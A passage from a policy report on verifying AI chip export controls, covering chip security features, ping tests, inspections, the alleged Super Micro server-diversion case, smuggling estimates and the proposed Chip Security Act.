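Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international agreements on AI, and only one of them relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two others use separate equipment. Network taps record the data passing between chips, and sensors measure quantities such as power use. The rest rely on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Because the layers are largely independent, a government that extracted its chips' keys would still have to falsify the power readings and keep its engineers quiet.

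This is a good reply to the objection that one stolen key would defeat the whole system, but most of it is still a plan. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and Baker and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around both the chip features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

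The six layers also serve a different purpose from the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Baker and colleagues intend them for states that have joined an agreement and use thousands of chips for months. A smuggler hiding a few hundred chips will not let technicians install sensors. The layers that remain for catching rogue actors are mainly informants and intelligence agencies, which could do the same work if the chips had no security features.

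### The danger of a lock that works

A lock that no owner could defeat would let whoever controlled the licenses shut down other people's computers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia as saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The security concern is real, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in avoiding new rules. Stealing one chip's key compromises that chip, but an attacker who took over the office that issues licenses could threaten every chip that needs a license.

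O'Gara and colleagues warn that an agency with this power would attract attackers even if it never misused the power. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because of technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks.

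Foreign buyers would also have to consider how the US government might use the lock. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Kellerman calls tracking combined with remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America." American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a feature Washington requires would reach customers almost everywhere. Kellerman thinks the government could plausibly order the companies to disable those customers' chips in wartime. Kellerman accepts that Hendrycks and colleagues instead want rivals to cooperate to prevent catastrophes. But a buyer has to judge what the lock would allow as well as what its designers intend. Fear of a shutdown would give foreign governments another reason to develop or buy chips without American locks, and those chips would not carry American location checks either.

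Sharing control could reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes chips whose rules a quorum of states could set. But each additional veto makes it harder to disable a chip that really has gone to a smuggler, especially if the buyer's own government has a vote.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act avoid most of this dispute by asking for location reports, not kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that ping software could not slow or stop a chip, even after someone moved it. The fund adds that location data would stay with the companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The lack of a kill switch answers the fear of a remote shutdown, but only part of Kellerman's concern, since the version of the bill Kellerman quotes would also let the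 Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. A system limited to reports also lacks the part of the strategy that would make a stolen chip useless to a thief.

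## Dummy servers and diverted shipments: can smugglers avoid the check?

Smugglers can also deceive the people who come to count the chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer."

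The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the manufacturer through Taiwan to that company, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

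To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They first showed the replicas to the manufacturer's compliance team during an audit in August 2025. Some reappeared in December for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Before the inspectors came, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

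Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development after an internal investigation.

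### What would expose a replica

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, look for signs that someone has moved the serial-number labels, and test whether the equipment works. Smugglers can forge serial numbers, so the two suggest using the numbers only for screening and then checking a powered-on chip's attestation, the signed proof of its identity. A replica with no working chip inside could not produce the signature.

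A better-equipped smuggler might hide a network link in the replica and pass the inspector's request to the real chip in China. But the inspector could time the reply. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen would add at least 17 ms to an exchange that should take place within one room.

The inspector would not have to start every machine. If a share f of the machines is fake and the inspector tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is approximately

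P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If every server in the warehouse is a replica, one test is enough. If 10 percent are replicas, 29 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding one, and if 1 percent are, it takes about 300 tests to get the same chance. The size of the warehouse hardly matters, as long as the inspector chooses the machines and the owner can't predict the choice.

Inspecting by video would save the auditor a trip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one, so the auditor should ask for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code. That helps show that the video is live, but it could still show a replica, so the auditor would need the signed reply here too.

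Who carries out the inspection also matters. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer did the first audit itself, and prosecutors accuse one of its senior executives of helping to direct the fraud. An insider at a server builder can falsify sales records and may be able to steer an audit, but can't produce a missing Nvidia chip's signature unless someone has first extracted the key stored inside the chip.

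### How many chips reach China

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET and cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Tavenner compares their computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

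The uncertainty is large because nobody can count undetected shipments. Feldgoise explained that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used those cases to build statistical models of the total. The result depends heavily on how much of the smuggling is hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half is hidden and ten times if 90 percent is, so estimates based on the same evidence can differ by a factor of five.

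Trade and procurement records give a more detailed picture of the routes. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, identifies three of them:

| Route | What C4ADS found | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
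| Importers with unclear ownership | One company, Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion in Nvidia imports | 2022 to 2025 |

The university purchases and the 50 shipments add up to about $15 million, roughly 3 percent of what prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants sent to China in a few weeks. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they include only chips that the available documents name. The $4.6 billion is the total of Megaspeed's reported imports, not an estimate of smuggling. The concern is that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

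The small purchases matter for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which focuses mainly on rogue actors. Fifty-six chips would add almost nothing to China's national supply, but a well-funded terrorist group could afford $1.7 million. The universities bought their chips through companies without official credentials, as part of larger contracts. A dealer willing to sell this way might also sell to a front company for a much more dangerous buyer.

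### Chips in boxes and chips for rent

Even a spoof-proof ping test would miss some evasion, because a chip can answer a landmark server only when it has power and a network connection. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the test can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

The alleged Super Micro scheme depended on this period. The company in Southeast Asia claimed to be storing its servers. A server in a box doesn't respond to pings, whether it is in Malaysia or on a ship to China, so a ping test would not have shown whether the claim was true.

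One remedy is a deadline for the first reply. The buyer would have to connect each chip within, say, three months of delivery, and officials would treat any chip that had not replied by then as missing until an inspector had seen it run. That deadline would have been too long to stop the shipments of April and May 2025, but the alleged scheme began around October 2023, so officials would have had reason to question the buyer long before most of the orders. The deadline would also burden honest customers whose datacenters were behind schedule, so they would need a way to ask for more time.

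Renting is harder to catch because the chips don't have to move. A company that can't legally import an H100 can pay to use one over the internet. A critique of chip tracking in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or working for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a ping test in both cases because its location would be the same. A ping test also wouldn't reveal that an importer's real owner is in a restricted country.

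Catching a restricted tenant requires information about people and companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend stricter checks on who owns a customer and audits of how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate both measures as medium in effectiveness, and on-site inspections and ping tests as high. Writing in September 2026, they treated US export regulation of cloud access as a future possibility.

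A chip's presence in China is also a less certain sign of smuggling than it was. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies. An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be legal, and officials would need a record of licensed chips to tell it from a smuggled one.

Hendrycks and colleagues model compute security on the control of nuclear material, where relying on declared sites has proved risky. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if they only checked whether registered chips were where their owners said, because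 a restricted buyer could be using chips at a legitimate address.

### Pings against inspections

These gaps would be a strong argument against ping tests if older methods found more chips for the same money. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined that question in CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*. According to Tavenner's interview, they compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, chip inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping tests.

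They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping tests met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modeled the cost of physical inspections and ping tests, and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping tests in any scenario.

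Part of the explanation is probably that a ping test can cover every connected chip, while inspectors have to take samples. Suppose someone has stolen 50 chips from a registered fleet of 100,000. By the formula above, a random check of 300 chips would have only about a 14 percent chance of including a stolen one, and a 95 percent chance would require checking nearly 6,000. A system that pings every chip would flag all 50 as soon as they failed to respond correctly. That is a considerable advantage against a rogue actor who needs few chips.

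The simulation is good evidence about cost, and because its result was uniform, it does not rest on one favorable guess. Its value still depends on whether the scenarios included smugglers who respond to the test, for instance by keeping chips in boxes or renting them. Finding more chips per dollar also doesn't show how much smuggling would fall. Feldgoise said that the extra cost would deter some smugglers, but that exactly how much is "unknowable." He also said that ping tests have serious limitations and that physical inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

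Feldgoise does not expect any system to stop all smuggling. He says the aim of enforcement is to find and break up large smuggling rings, and that location checks help mainly by producing leads. Someone then has to follow those leads. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but they think even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources.

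### Costs, and calling chips back

Ping tests are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The network would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year if spread over the roughly 100,000 chips in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, and $2.50 to $12.50 over a million chips, a tiny fraction of the price of an H100. The full system would cost more, because these figures exclude the investigators who would have to visit a site after a failed test.

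Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper physical check, the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

Datacenters already remove and replace chips when they fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year. BIS could lend owners a replacement while it held the original. To limit the burden on embassies, the program could begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

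Return requests would have been a problem for the alleged Super Micro scheme, because they work on chips in storage as well as chips in use. An owner who kept a few real chips to show visitors would be unlikely to have the specific ones requested.

Inspections by mail failed the security test set by CSET's researchers, while Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. The disagreement seems to be about how carefully the receiving office would check the chips. Smugglers could put the requested serial number on a different chip or send a replica, and a clerk who only read the label would accept either. Requiring a signed reply from the chip would catch both tricks.

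The deadline is a harder weakness to fix. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so smugglers could return a chip from China in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established carrier, whose records would make a false point of departure harder to hide. Smugglers who had already resold the chips would also have to persuade the buyers, repeatedly, to give them up at a day's notice.

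### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the product.

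The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would decide which option to require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends this flexibility, arguing that some datacenters are not connected to outside networks and so could not answer a ping. It also quotes a clause from an earlier version that rules out requiring geofencing or kill switches.

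Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because it would allow inspections at regular, predictable intervals. An owner who knew the date could move or replace the evidence beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the Super Micro indictment supports the point, since the defendants allegedly prepared their replicas before the Commerce Department's visit. The text leaves the department free to choose dates at random or require inspectors to switch on the machines, but does not oblige it to do either.

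Rehman also thinks a year is too long, and notes that the May 2025 version set shorter deadlines. But the year is a maximum, so the department could act sooner. The text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it favors methods companies can already use over more secure chips they have yet to design.

Supporters hope to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to amend the bill with three export-control measures aimed at China, which Beijing condemned (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, the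 act was still one of three chip bills in contention, Bot Mutiny reported. The R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that using the defense bill inhibits debate about the proposal.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time on a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the year-end defense package. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal then, and negotiators expected to release the defense bill's final text later that month.
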